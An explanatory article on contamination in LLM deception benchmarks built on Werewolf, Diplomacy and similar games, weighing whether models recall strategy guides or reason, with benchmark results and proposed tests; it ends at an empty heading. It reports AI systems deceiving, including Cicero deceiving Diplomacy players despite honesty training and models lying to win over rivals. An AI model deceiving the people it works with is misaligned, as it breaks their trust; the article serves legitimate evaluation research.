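# Recall or reasoning: contamination in deception tests based on Werewolf, Diplomacy and other popular games

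## The games, the deception tests built on them, and what contamination means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can mislead the people and programs they talk to, and researchers want to know how well they do it. Researchers often test this by having several models play a game that rewards lying, usually Werewolf, Avalon, Among Us or Diplomacy. All four are popular, and their players have spent years, in some cases decades, writing strategy guides and posting records of their matches online, where the companies that train language models collect much of their text. A model that bluffs well at Werewolf may be working out what the other players will believe, or it may be repeating what Werewolf players usually do. Anyone who wants to use its score to predict how it would deceive outside the game needs to know which it is doing.

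### Werewolf and Diplomacy

Werewolf, which many players know as Mafia, is a social deduction game in which some players hold secret roles and the others must identify them through talk and votes. House rules differ widely, but Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle where language models play one another, offers a convenient fixed version. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes games between eight models, with roles assigned at random. Two players are Werewolves and know each other's role. The other six form the Village: a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers without special powers. None of these six knows anyone else's role.

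Play alternates between night and day. At night, the Doctor chooses a player to protect, but cannot choose themselves or the same player two nights in a row. The Seer chooses a player and learns that player's role. The Werewolves vote on whom to kill. In the morning, a moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and vote on whom to exile. The player with the most votes leaves and reveals their role. If the vote is tied, no one leaves. The Village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they equal the other players in number. The Werewolves can win by the end of the second day if the Doctor guesses wrong on both nights and the Village exiles an innocent player on both days, leaving two Werewolves and two Villagers.

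A Werewolf has to pose as a Villager in each day's discussion, and it usually has to help exile a real one. The Seer, by contrast, has true information that nobody else can check, and a Seer who shares it shows the Werewolves whom to kill next.

Diplomacy has no secret roles. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play the "full-press" form, in which players negotiate before each round of moves, either privately or in messages to the whole table. Everyone then submits orders at the same time, and fixed rules resolve them. Players need allies, because a lone army can rarely dislodge a defended one, but no rule makes an agreement binding. France can promise Germany that it will stay out of Burgundy and order an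 army there the same season, and Germany finds out when the orders are revealed.

### How the games became tests

Researchers studied lying in games before language models existed, as *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) notes. The best-known early AI case is Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta presented in 2022. It combined a language model with a strategic planner and played at a human level. Meta had trained it to be honest, but later analysis found that it deceived other players anyway, according to the short history in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). Cicero had also trained extensively on records of human Diplomacy games.

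General-purpose chatbots followed within a year. In Hoodwinked, a 2023 test built around a text-based murder game, stronger models deceived better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that this was because they talked more persuasively in the discussion, while their other actions changed less. Other groups adapted Avalon, in which hidden traitors sabotage a team's quests, and Among Us, in which a spaceship's crew looks for impostors.

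Researchers use these games partly because hidden information gives some players a reason to lie and the others a reason to look for lies, which is why *AVCORP* (2026) calls them "natural testbeds" for deception. The games also run over many turns, and *AI Deception* (2025) argues for interactive tests because a single question and answer may not bring out deception that needs several exchanges to develop. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, point out that the rules determine the winner, whereas the usual practice is to ask another language model to grade a conversation, which is expensive and noisy and which a model can learn to exploit. Kelly (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, adds that researchers can use Werewolf to study both lying and lie detection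 safely, since nothing real is at stake. Many designers also believe that a live game resists memorisation.

What the tests score varies a good deal, and the measures are not interchangeable.

Winning is the simplest. For Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues combine survival, territory and victory in one number:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + 1_winner × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the model dropped out, or the final year if it lasted that long. SC is the number of supply centres it held then. The last term applies only to a winner and adds a point for every remaining year, so a model that wins in 1920 in a game due to end in 1925 gains five points. No term measures deception, so a model could score highly with honest alliances and good tactics. To test lying directly, the team ran a separate experiment. They put a model in charge of Turkey, made all six other powers its enemies, and told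 it to win them over by one prescribed method. Lies and sincere apologies both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though one small model, Mistral-Small, played all six of the other powers.

Other tests examine what players say. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has every player in a game of Werewolf privately label each of its own statements as honest or deceptive, and every listener rate how suspicious the statement sounded. The labels give a count of lies, and the ratings show how many the other players caught. The paper's method is more useful than its rates. The abstract reports deceptive statements in 31% of the Werewolves' turns, but in the breakdown by role, Werewolves label 56 of 74 statements deceptive and Villagers label 107 of 150. If honest players call most of their own remarks deceptive, the label covers hedging and caution as well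 as lies.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia among copies of GPT-4o, then asked a second model, which had not played, to pick out the mafia from transcripts that left out the roles. The second model did worse on these games than on 28 games between humans, which Kao takes as a sign that the models hid better. But it may have found human liars easier to spot for some other reason, such as the way people type.

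He and colleagues also use votes, measuring the share of the majority's votes that land on a hidden player. A lower share means a better disguise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues are sceptical of such figures in Werewolf. In their games, every model scored near the maximum for successful voting and had a precision of around 0.65 in identifying opponents. Players tended to settle on one target during the discussion and then vote together, so votes reflected conformity more than private judgement. A Werewolf may also vote against its own partner to keep its cover.

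### A current example: the Game Arena results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games of Werewolf among eight models that were current in February 2026. They did not rank by raw win rate, because a model that happened to draw the stronger side more often would look better than it was. Their method starts from the win rate of each model in each role:

v(model, role) = games won in that role ÷ games played in that role

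For two models A and B and a given role, the margin is v(A, role) − v(B, role). The method treats rating as a game with three imaginary players. One picks model A to make the margin large, another picks model B to make it small, and the third picks the role in which the two models differ most. This gives more weight to the roles that separate good models from bad ones. The solution is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over the three choices from which no player gains by deviating. If there are several, the researchers use the one that spreads over as many models and roles as possible. A model's rating is its average margin against opponents and roles drawn from that distribution.

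| Model | Equilibrium rating (95% interval) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 |
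| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 |

A score of zero is break-even, and only the top model reaches it. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gives the same order, with the weakest model's rating fixed at zero. Some models next to each other in the ranking, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are too close to order with confidence.

The overall rating measures more than deception, because only two of the eight seats belong to Werewolves and the other six reward finding liars or being believed while telling the truth. The breakdown by role is more informative about deception. Both Gemini models contributed positively in every role, including Werewolf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lost ground as the Seer, which the researchers interpret as trouble passing on true information without attracting suspicion. GPT-5 mini was weak in every role.

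Stronger models have appeared since. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) tests models on Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, with copies of one model playing the good team and copies of another playing the evil team. Over 386 games, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. It was rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and would be expected to win about 92% of their games.

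### Being able to deceive and choosing to

In Werewolf, the rules assign a player the role of liar, and the prompt tells the model to win for its team. A good result is evidence of deception capability, which is how well a model misleads others when it tries or is told to. This definition fits a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), according to which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Deception propensity is how often a model chooses to mislead when it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities in general as systematic tendencies in behaviour and argues that they need their own measures.

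Casey and colleagues built a game in which four agents choose among four rooms, one of which costs points to enter. One agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to lie or keep quiet. Depending on the model, the informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% to 100% of runs, under a broad definition that includes staying silent while another player heads for the bad room. Even so, a Werewolf leaderboard has no comparable measure of how often a model deceives without being told to, because playing a werewolf well requires deception.

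### Item contamination and strategy contamination

The worry about contamination began with written exams for language models. Item contamination means that the exact test questions, positions or transcripts were in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for it in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions and found 13.8% with the correct answer. They then hid one of the wrong options and asked six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. Knowing the subject helps little with this task, because a question can have any number of wrong answers. But some options can be guessed, such as the missing number in an evenly spaced series, so not every match proves that a model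 had seen the question.

Games can be contaminated too. Game Arena publishes its complete match records, with the models' written reasoning where available, and a future model may well train on them. A new match of Werewolf will have different roles and speeches, and will soon stop resembling any stored match, but knowledge of how to play still carries over. Strategy contamination means that the training data included advice on how to play the tested game, but not the particular match.

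Game Arena's pilot games show what such advice can look like. Before settling on their rules, the designers had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in a version that let the Doctor protect the same player every night. The Village won 73.4% of 500 games. The designers attributed this to a simple plan in which the Seer announces their role at once and the Doctor protects them from then on. After the designers barred repeated protection and made several other changes, the Village's share fell to 56.7%. A strategy guide could state the plan in one sentence, but a capable player could also work it out from the rules alone. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do not claim to know which happened.

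Besides strategic advice, a model may have picked up a game's rules and conventions. It may know that the Seer in Werewolf inspects one player a night, or that "A Par-Pic" in Diplomacy orders the army in Paris to Picardy. Test designers often welcome this. Game Arena's designers copied a large poker site's hand-history format for their poker contest, partly because models had probably seen plenty of it and would have no trouble with the layout. This knowledge does little harm as long as the test uses the familiar rules. Strategic advice is more of a problem, because a model can use it in place of the thinking that researchers hope to measure.

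A model can also learn how players talk. Regular Werewolf players accuse whoever has been quiet, demand reasons for yesterday's vote and protest that they are just a Villager. By copying this style, a model can sound like an innocent player without having a plan. This would matter most in a test like Kao's, where the judge is a language model that sees only the transcript and may be more likely to rate players who talk this way as innocent.

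### Recall and reasoning

Contamination describes the training data, not whether a model draws on that data in a given match. Recall means choosing a move or message because training data linked it to the named or recognised game, while reasoning means choosing one by working out its consequences from the stated rules and the current situation.

Real play mixes recall and reasoning. A person who joins a Diplomacy club reads the guides and learns the standard openings, but still has to decide whether a particular neighbour is about to attack. Such a player can still reason, and a bluff recommended by a book is still a bluff. A model can likewise start from a remembered plan and adjust it to what the other players do.

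The Seer's plan shows how hard it can be to tell recall from reasoning in a match record, because both can produce the same move. Under the final Game Arena rules, the Doctor can protect the Seer one night but not the next. A model running on recall might announce that it is the Seer on the first day because that is what Seers do, relying on protection that will lapse. A model that reasons would take the lapse into account, and might still announce its role if it judged that naming a Werewolf was worth being killed.

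## Arguments over whether a live game can be memorised

Some designers argue that a live game resists memorisation because it gives a model nothing fixed to remember. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the depth of play in their games "precludes rote memorization", and Duffy and colleagues list "Resistant to Memorization" among the merits of Diplomacy. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *LieCraft*, arguing that the internet is full of strategy guides for such games and that models may have learned their strategies from them. None of the three teams tested its claim by measuring memorisation in a deception game.

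### Why a model cannot replay a stored match

The argument that a live game resists memorisation is easiest to make for Diplomacy. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) studies the version without negotiation. On the first turn, the seven players have 22 units between them and can combine their orders in 10^22.3 ways, or about 20 sextillion. The researchers also multiplied together the number of legal actions at every turn of recorded human games, and the median result was 10^896.8. No archive could hold more than a tiny fraction of the possible games, and negotiation adds variety that this figure leaves out.

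Opponents can also exploit a predictable player. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) points out that Diplomacy players, who move simultaneously, usually have to randomise between several plans for this reason. If a model always followed the same guide, anyone who had read it could easily exploit the model. Similarly, if the Werewolves in Werewolf always kept quiet on the first day, their silence would give them away.

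Werewolf also has no known solution that a model could have memorised. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first proof of an optimal strategy for any version with a Detective, the equivalent of the Seer, but it covers only games with one Detective and one Mafia member. For larger Mafias, researchers have only upper and lower bounds on each side's chances of winning. Brand's strategy also relies on cryptographically signed anonymous messages, which let the Detective steer the vote without revealing who they are, and people do not play Mafia that way. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider an exact solution of their own eight-player game computationally infeasible.

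A model that has read good advice may still fail to use it. *FlashAdventure* (2025) offers indirect evidence from adventure games. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for contamination by asking them about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o showed contamination or invented details on three of ten questions, and Claude showed no sign of contamination. Yet Claude played better, and in one case GPT-4o knew what the game required and did not do it. Ten questions are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a guide in the training data must have raised a score.

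Duffy and colleagues also point to how their models played. Kimi-K2, for example, was aggressive towards weak opponents and restrained towards strong ones. The team takes such adjustments, along with the timing of betrayals, as signs of strategic reasoning "beyond pattern matching". That may be right, but not provoking a stronger neighbour is also ordinary advice that a model could have learned from a guide.

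### Why advice may carry over to a new match

Olson and colleagues have a broader concern than the replaying of a match. They object that games such as Among Us, Diplomacy and Avalon either demand spatial reasoning or are so familiar that "a vast number of strategy guides and playbooks are available online". They do not say which objection applies to which game, and Diplomacy, which is played on a map, could fall under either. They built their own hidden-role game to avoid both problems.

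Reddy and Karmakar count as contamination both exact copies of a test problem and blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that preserve its structure. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), which presents a different set of game-like tests, supports this broader view by raising the possibility that a model has absorbed "solution patterns or heuristics" rather than the test items themselves.

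A strategy can be far shorter than the list of games it covers. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, give an example for the version without a Detective. When R players are left, numbered from 1 to R, they all announce a random whole number between 0 and R − 1 at the same moment. They add up the numbers, divide by R, add one to the remainder, and vote out the player with that number. If five players announce 3, 0, 4, 1 and 4, the total is 12, the remainder is 2, and player 3 leaves. The Mafia cannot steer the result, because a single honest random number is enough to make it random. Braverman and colleagues prove that the citizens have no better strategy. These instructions cover every assignment of roles in a town of any size, but they suit a game in which discussion is worthless, unlike the game that researchers use to study lying.

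Game Arena's chess contest provides some indirect evidence that models memorise parts of live games. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence. The weaker ones often proposed illegal moves, but typically only 10–20% of these errors came in the first half of a game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. The team then ran a second contest in which every game began from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed. In both contests, the models played about equally well in the opening, and the gaps between them appeared in the middle game. Memorised openings may therefore have helped the weaker models avoid early mistakes without determining the ranking.

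Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, takes a position between the two camps. The test is a war game between two models, with private software and a new map for every match, so no model can have memorised a fixed solution. Ricci concedes that general game-playing habits could still carry over. The prompt had also contained two tactical hints, one of which was to scout early with a drone. Ricci counts these as contamination because they weaken the claim that the models discovered their strategies themselves. By that standard, the same hints in a model's training data would also be contamination.

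The models tested by Duffy and colleagues often ordered units to stay where they were, which wastes a turn, and the team suspects the cause was "a lack of training data on Diplomacy strategy". If so, training a model on more strategy writing should improve its play, and its score would depend partly on its training data.

Matthew Lyle Olson is an author of both the Diplomacy paper and *LieCraft*, two papers that appeared at the same conference. Their claims about memorisation can both be true, though the wording makes them look harder to reconcile. Duffy and colleagues deny that memorisation can solve Diplomacy, while Olson and colleagues warn that it can help a model play such games.

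### Counting games of Werewolf

Game Arena's version of Werewolf, with its two Werewolves, Seer, Doctor and four Villagers, is small enough to count. Eight different roles would allow 8! = 40,320 deals, but swapping the two Werewolves or rearranging the four Villagers changes nothing. The number of distinct deals is therefore:

8! ÷ (2! × 4!) = 40,320 ÷ 48 = 840

The choices made on the first night multiply this number. Suppose the Doctor protects one of the seven other players, the Seer inspects one of the seven others, and the Werewolves attack one of the six players outside their team. Each deal then allows 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 different nights, so the game can reach the first morning in 246,960 ways. The discussion that follows can go in too many ways to count.

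Game Arena's 31,472 games average about 37 for each possible arrangement of roles. A model trained on those records would therefore probably encounter every arrangement many times, but almost never the same conversation twice.

One piece of advice is that a Seer who finds a Werewolf on the first night should announce it in the morning. This does not depend on who sits where, so it works the same way in all 840 deals. A Seer who inspects one of the seven other players at random will find one of the two Werewolves in 2/7 of games, or about 29%. A second sentence, advising a Seer who finds an innocent player to wait another day, covers the other 71%, so two sentences are enough to tell any Seer who survives the night what to do on the first morning.

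Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, estimated how much such advice can achieve. In Wang's simulations, the Seer saves up findings and reveals them all in a round fixed in advance, and Wang looked for the best round for each mix of players. With two Werewolves, it was:

| Villagers at the start | Best round for the Seer to reveal |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 |
| 10 to 12 | 4 |

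Game Arena's eight-player game has two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers. If a fifth Villager replaces the Doctor, the Seer should reveal their role in round two, and the Village wins about 47% of games. If another Villager replaces the Seer as well, Wang's formula gives the Village about a 23% chance of winning. A Seer who follows one memorised plan can therefore roughly double the Village's chances.

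Wang's calculation assumes that nobody else may claim to be the Seer. In a real game, a Werewolf can make the same claim, and the others must decide whom to believe. Guides can cover this too, with advice that a Werewolf can follow however the roles are dealt, such as "If the Seer accuses you, say that you are the real Seer." But the Werewolf still has to invent inspections that fit what happened each night and persuade players who have already formed opinions of both claimants. A model could therefore recall the idea of claiming to be the Seer and still have to reason about how to make the claim convincing.

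The large number of possible matches rules out replaying a transcript. It does not stop a model from applying a guide.

### Diplomacy's fixed start and open middle

Unlike Werewolf, Diplomacy starts from the same position every time. The 20 sextillion combinations on the first turn come from seven players acting at once, but a power with three units chooses from only roughly a thousand sets of orders, because each unit has about ten legal orders on average. Those sets are the same in every game. Experienced players know which are worth playing and have named them, as chess players name their openings. In the Lepanto, for example, Italy sets out by sea against Turkey with Austria's consent.

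A model could memorise a Diplomacy opening order by order, which comes close to item contamination. Duffy and colleagues' main benchmark is exposed to this because the tested model played France in all 20 games, always against six copies of the same opponent. It could have used one memorised French opening in every game.

But an opening covers only the first year or two, and these games could run until 1925. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, a player can control up to 17 units, with an average of 26 legal orders each. That gives one player about 10^24 possible sets of orders in a single turn. Exact positions will rarely recur after the opening, so a model that relies on recall has to fall back on general principles, such as supporting its own attacks.

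Negotiation also mixes the familiar and the new. "Let us both keep our armies out of Burgundy" is a sensible proposal from France to Germany in almost any game, and a model could memorise it. Whether Germany will believe it in 1908, after France broke the same promise in 1905, depends on the history of that particular game, which no guide contains. Recall should therefore help most with openings and stock proposals, and least with repairing or exploiting a relationship late in the game. A final score based on territory and survival does not separate these skills.

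### What each view predicts

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that researchers can separate the two only by comparing tasks at different distances from a model's training data. There are three main ways to do this with games. A relabelled game keeps the rules and choices of a known game but describes them in other words. A rule variant changes at least one rule of a known game, so good play may change too. A playbook is written strategy advice added to the model's prompt before it plays.

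| Change to the test | If the model mostly reasons | If the model mostly recalls advice |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled game | It plays about as well as before | It plays worse, unless it recognises the game |
| Rule variant | It adapts to the new rule | It keeps making moves that suited the old rule |
| Added playbook | It gains little in any game | It gains little in familiar games and much more in unfamiliar ones |

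These are extremes, and a model that starts from remembered advice and adapts it should fall somewhere in between.

A drop in performance after relabelling would suggest recall, provided the new description is as clear as the old one. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because a capable model may recognise a game with two secret killers and a nightly victim whatever the roles are called. New words can also alter the game framing, meaning the cues that the model is playing a game in which lying is allowed. If a model deceives less when the Werewolves become corrupt hospital managers, it may be less willing to lie rather than less able to.

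A model may score lower on a rule variant simply because the new rule makes the game harder, so the kind of mistake it makes is more informative than the score. Suppose that two players claim to be the Detective in a game of five or more players with a single Mafia member. If honest players never make false claims, one of the two must be the Mafia member, and Brand shows that the town is certain to win if it votes out both in turn. Game Arena's Werewolf has two Werewolves, so the same response can eliminate the Village's Seer and still leave the second Werewolf in play. A model that votes out both claimants without considering the second Werewolf is probably applying a remembered rule.

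Small changes can also upset the balance of a game. Braverman and colleagues found that without a Detective, the two sides have comparable chances when the Mafia's size is proportional to the square root of the number of players. With even one Detective, the Mafia has to be a fixed share of all players to have comparable chances. Advice about how boldly to play in one version could easily be wrong for the other.

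Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose nine games for *GameBench* that, as far as they knew, had no published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums. GPT-4 had still learned the rules, and they could not tell whether its training data also included strategy advice. To find out, they proposed giving the model a strategy guide to one of these games and comparing its improvement with the improvement from a guide to a well-documented game. A much larger gain in the obscure game would suggest that the model had not learned its strategy in training. They left the experiment to future work.

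A large gain could also occur because a model knows something but doesn't act on it until the prompt brings it up, as happened with GPT-4o in the adventure games. Duffy and colleagues suspect their models had seen too little Diplomacy strategy, even though the game is old and well documented. If a playbook greatly improves play, the models may have lacked the advice, or they may have known it and not used it. To find out which, researchers would also have to ask the models what they know about Diplomacy strategy before giving them the playbook.

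## What models know about these games and how they play them

The web has plenty of writing about Werewolf and Diplomacy. Members of forums such as Mafiascum play whole games of Mafia in writing, and the threads stay online after everyone knows who was lying. Diplomacy players have been writing about openings, alliances and betrayal since the days when they played by post. Researchers keep adding material. *InMind* (2025) came with recordings of 30 full games of Avalon between people, annotated with the players' strategies during play and their reflections afterwards. Another collection holds more than 100 hours of filmed Werewolf under 15 sets of rules.

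It is harder to establish whether a particular model trained on any of this, because most companies don't release their training data. Some developers of open models do, and a researcher could search that data for Mafiascum threads or articles on the Lepanto opening, but nobody seems to have published such a search. It would reveal little about models from Google or OpenAI anyway, so researchers have mostly questioned the models instead.

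### Asking a model to recite

In a recitation test, researchers ask a model to reproduce a text it would be unlikely to guess, and compare the result with the original. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) ran such a test on Ace Attorney, a video game in which the player is a defence lawyer who reads witnesses' testimony and presents evidence that contradicts it. The witnesses tell the same lies every time, so a model that remembers the script knows the answers. This is a clear case of item contamination. The result is only indirect evidence about Werewolf, where players make up their lies during the game.

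The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence list and the cross-examination script for the game's first two cases. They scored the answers with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The real scripts of the two cases already score 0.599 when compared with each other, presumably because both are courtroom dialogue with some of the same characters. Only a score well above that suggests that a model knows a particular case. These are the results for eight of the models:

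| Model | Similarity, first case | Similarity, second case | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.867 | 0.867 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.816 | 6 |
| o1 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.755 | 0.812 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.708 | 0.830 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.491 | 0.734 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.586 | 0.625 | 1 |

Across all 11 models, the correlation between similarity and game score was 0.77. The researchers conclude that memorised scripts account for part of the high scores, which is plausible. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the scripts about as closely as o1 did and scored only 6, while o1 scored 26, so knowing the script was not enough to do well. Stronger models also tend to remember more and reason better, so some correlation would appear even if no model used its memory during play.

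The team then tried to stop the models from relying on memory. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game, and made them justify every action. They report that the correlation between similarity and score disappeared, but their figures show it falling from 0.87 to 0.62. Their significance levels fit a comparison of only six models. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.81 fails the usual test of significance, so a fairly strong link may have survived. They also found that the new ranking matched the quality of the models' reasoning, but o3, one of the ranked models, judged that quality.

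A test on Super Mario Bros. shows why the baseline matters. The same team had five models describe the layout of the first level and scored how similar each description was to one from a fan wiki. The best score, 0.753 from o3, doesn't show that the model was reciting, because the wiki's description of the second level would have scored 0.845.

The team did not test Tetris or 2048 for contamination, reasoning that these games have too many possible positions for overlap with the training data to matter. That argument applies only to item contamination. One of the team's prompts for 2048 advised the models to keep their highest tiles in a corner, advice that works in almost any position.

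Researchers could easily build a recitation test for Mafia by showing a model the first half of a forum game and asking it for the next post. Success would prove item contamination, which matters little in a live game. Strategy advice does carry over to live games, but it has no fixed wording to test for. Hundreds of people have told new Seers when to reveal themselves, each in their own way, and a model could have learned the advice without being able to quote any of them.

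### Asking what a model knows

Questions about particular situations are better suited to finding this kind of knowledge. *FlashAdventure* asked ten questions about what to do at specific points in five games, each representing a different genre. It counted three suspect answers from GPT-4o, but this count does not separate real memories from invented details.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger check with a control. It tested models on official Pokémon games, which fans have documented exhaustively, and on two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions and mechanics, about which very little has been written. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 200 questions about the official games correctly and 58 of 200 about the fan-made ones. General knowledge of how Pokémon games work would have helped with both sets, so the gap of 142 questions comes largely from knowledge of the particular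 games.

Copying this design for deception games would take some care. A model that had never read about Werewolf could still work out that a Seer who has found a Werewolf should consider speaking up, whereas no model could deduce where a Pokémon game hides an item. A sensible answer to a strategy question is therefore weak evidence that the model has read a guide. Questions about players' slang would give stronger evidence. For example, Mafia players use the word "bussing", which does not appear in the game's rules, for voting against your own partner to protect your cover.

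Recalled knowledge sometimes appears in a model's reasoning during a game. *TALES* (2025), which tests models on text adventures, quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning when its character's sword began to glow blue. The model wrote that the danger might be a grue, a monster from the 1980s adventure Zork, and that its lantern should keep grues away. The game had not yet mentioned grues. The equivalent in Werewolf would be a model whose private reasoning treats a role that is not in the game as a possible threat. Researchers with access to models' written reasoning could look for such slips. But a model can also follow a remembered tip without writing down where it came from, so finding no slips is only weak evidence that it isn't relying on recall.

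### The gap between knowing and doing

Exposure to a game in training can raise a model's score only if what the model learned affects its moves, and often it does not. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between what a model can state about good play and how it plays.

GPT-4o failed to act on what it knew in one adventure game, but the example isn't very clean because the model also had trouble using the screen. It was so bad at finding buttons and objects that the researchers used another program to locate them. With the same supporting software, GPT-4o completed 4.6% of the milestones in the adventure games tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 6.6%. At that level, trouble with seeing and clicking could hide the benefit of almost any knowledge.

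The same researchers also gave Claude the correct list of subtasks for two of the games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, Claude reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without the list and all of them in 758 turns with it. In an office escape game, where the player has to recognise complex patterns, Claude did not reach the first milestone even with the list. The list helped when Claude only had to follow it, but not when Claude still had a hard problem to solve. Werewolf contains both kinds of task. A player can announce a role on the first day in one sentence, but has to think carefully to defend that claim against a rival Seer.

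The gap between knowing a game and playing it well remains in text games, where models don't have to read a screen. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple game in which two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred outcome. GPT-4 could state this solution but did not play it. *Position* (2024), a paper on testing theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend), distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another player will do, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well on that prediction. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a model needs the first to predict rock and the second to respond with paper. The paper argues that benchmarks should measure the two separately.

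The word game Decrypto comes closer to deception. One player, Alice, gives hints that should let a teammate identify a secret code while a rival, Eve, listens in. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) asked models playing Alice what Eve would guess from their hints. Some predicted that Eve would get the code, which is a reason to choose different hints. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models did worse at the game than people and even than simple programs that only compare word meanings, and the reasoning models did worse than older models not trained to reason.

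A lie has to suit the person who hears it, so a liar must use predictions about that person when choosing what to say. A model might know every standard Werewolf bluff, predict that the Seer will see through one of them, and use it anyway. It would then score poorly despite heavy exposure to the game, so a low deception score doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination.

### Rules from another version of Werewolf

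Some of what a model has learned about Werewolf will be wrong for the match it is playing. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, observed that language models "tend to heavily rely on prior knowledge of specific game rules" and so adopt strategies that do not fit the current version or break its rules. They gave this as a reason for building their own set of practice questions and did not count how often it happened.

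The versions differ enough to cause mistakes. In Du and Zhang's seven-player game, a Guard protects one player each night and may choose themselves, but Game Arena's Doctor may not. Agarwal and colleagues use the same eight roles as Game Arena but require a majority to exile a player, whereas Game Arena exiles whoever gets the most votes. A model that applies the wrong version's rules could attempt an illegal protection, or treat three votes as enough to exile a rival when it needs four.

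Mistakes like these are better evidence of recall than good moves are, because reasoning from the stated rules would not produce them, though careless reading might. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the errors match the rules of another well-known version of the game or are random. Du and Zhang did not check this.

They did measure how well models understood their version. On yes-or-no questions about the rules and simple situations, GPT-4 and GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, both scored about 85%. The smallest of the eight models scored 58%, not far above guessing. Du and Zhang then had each model play 30 games as the Sheriff, a player who decides the speaking order and sums up the discussion before the vote. GLM-3, an older Zhipu model, filled all the other seats. The study used two measures of influence:

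Ratio = other players' average trust in the Sheriff ÷ their average trust in one another

Decision change = share of the other players who switch to the Sheriff's choice after the summary

A ratio above 1 means that the others trusted the Sheriff more than each other. GLM-4 had the highest ratio, 1.17, and GPT-4 reached 1.09, while every open model with up to 34 billion parameters fell below 1. The models ranked differently on decision change. Mistral-7B, which scored only 76% on the rules, persuaded 15% of the other players, and GPT-4 persuaded 11%.

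Training four of the open models on the practice questions gave mixed results. InternLM-20B improved from 79% to 85% on the rules, and its decision change rose from 7% to 11%. Decision change fell in the other three, most sharply in Mistral-7B, which went from 15% to 3% while its knowledge of the rules barely changed. The training may have made some models worse speakers. Knowing the rules and swaying a vote were largely separate abilities, at least in these older models.

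Sheriffs who were secretly Werewolves had the least success. Du and Zhang attribute this to the fact that most of the players a Werewolf has to persuade are on the other side. These are the relevant games for studying deception, but the overall averages combine them with games in which the Sheriff was not a Werewolf.

### Keeping a secret in Chameleon

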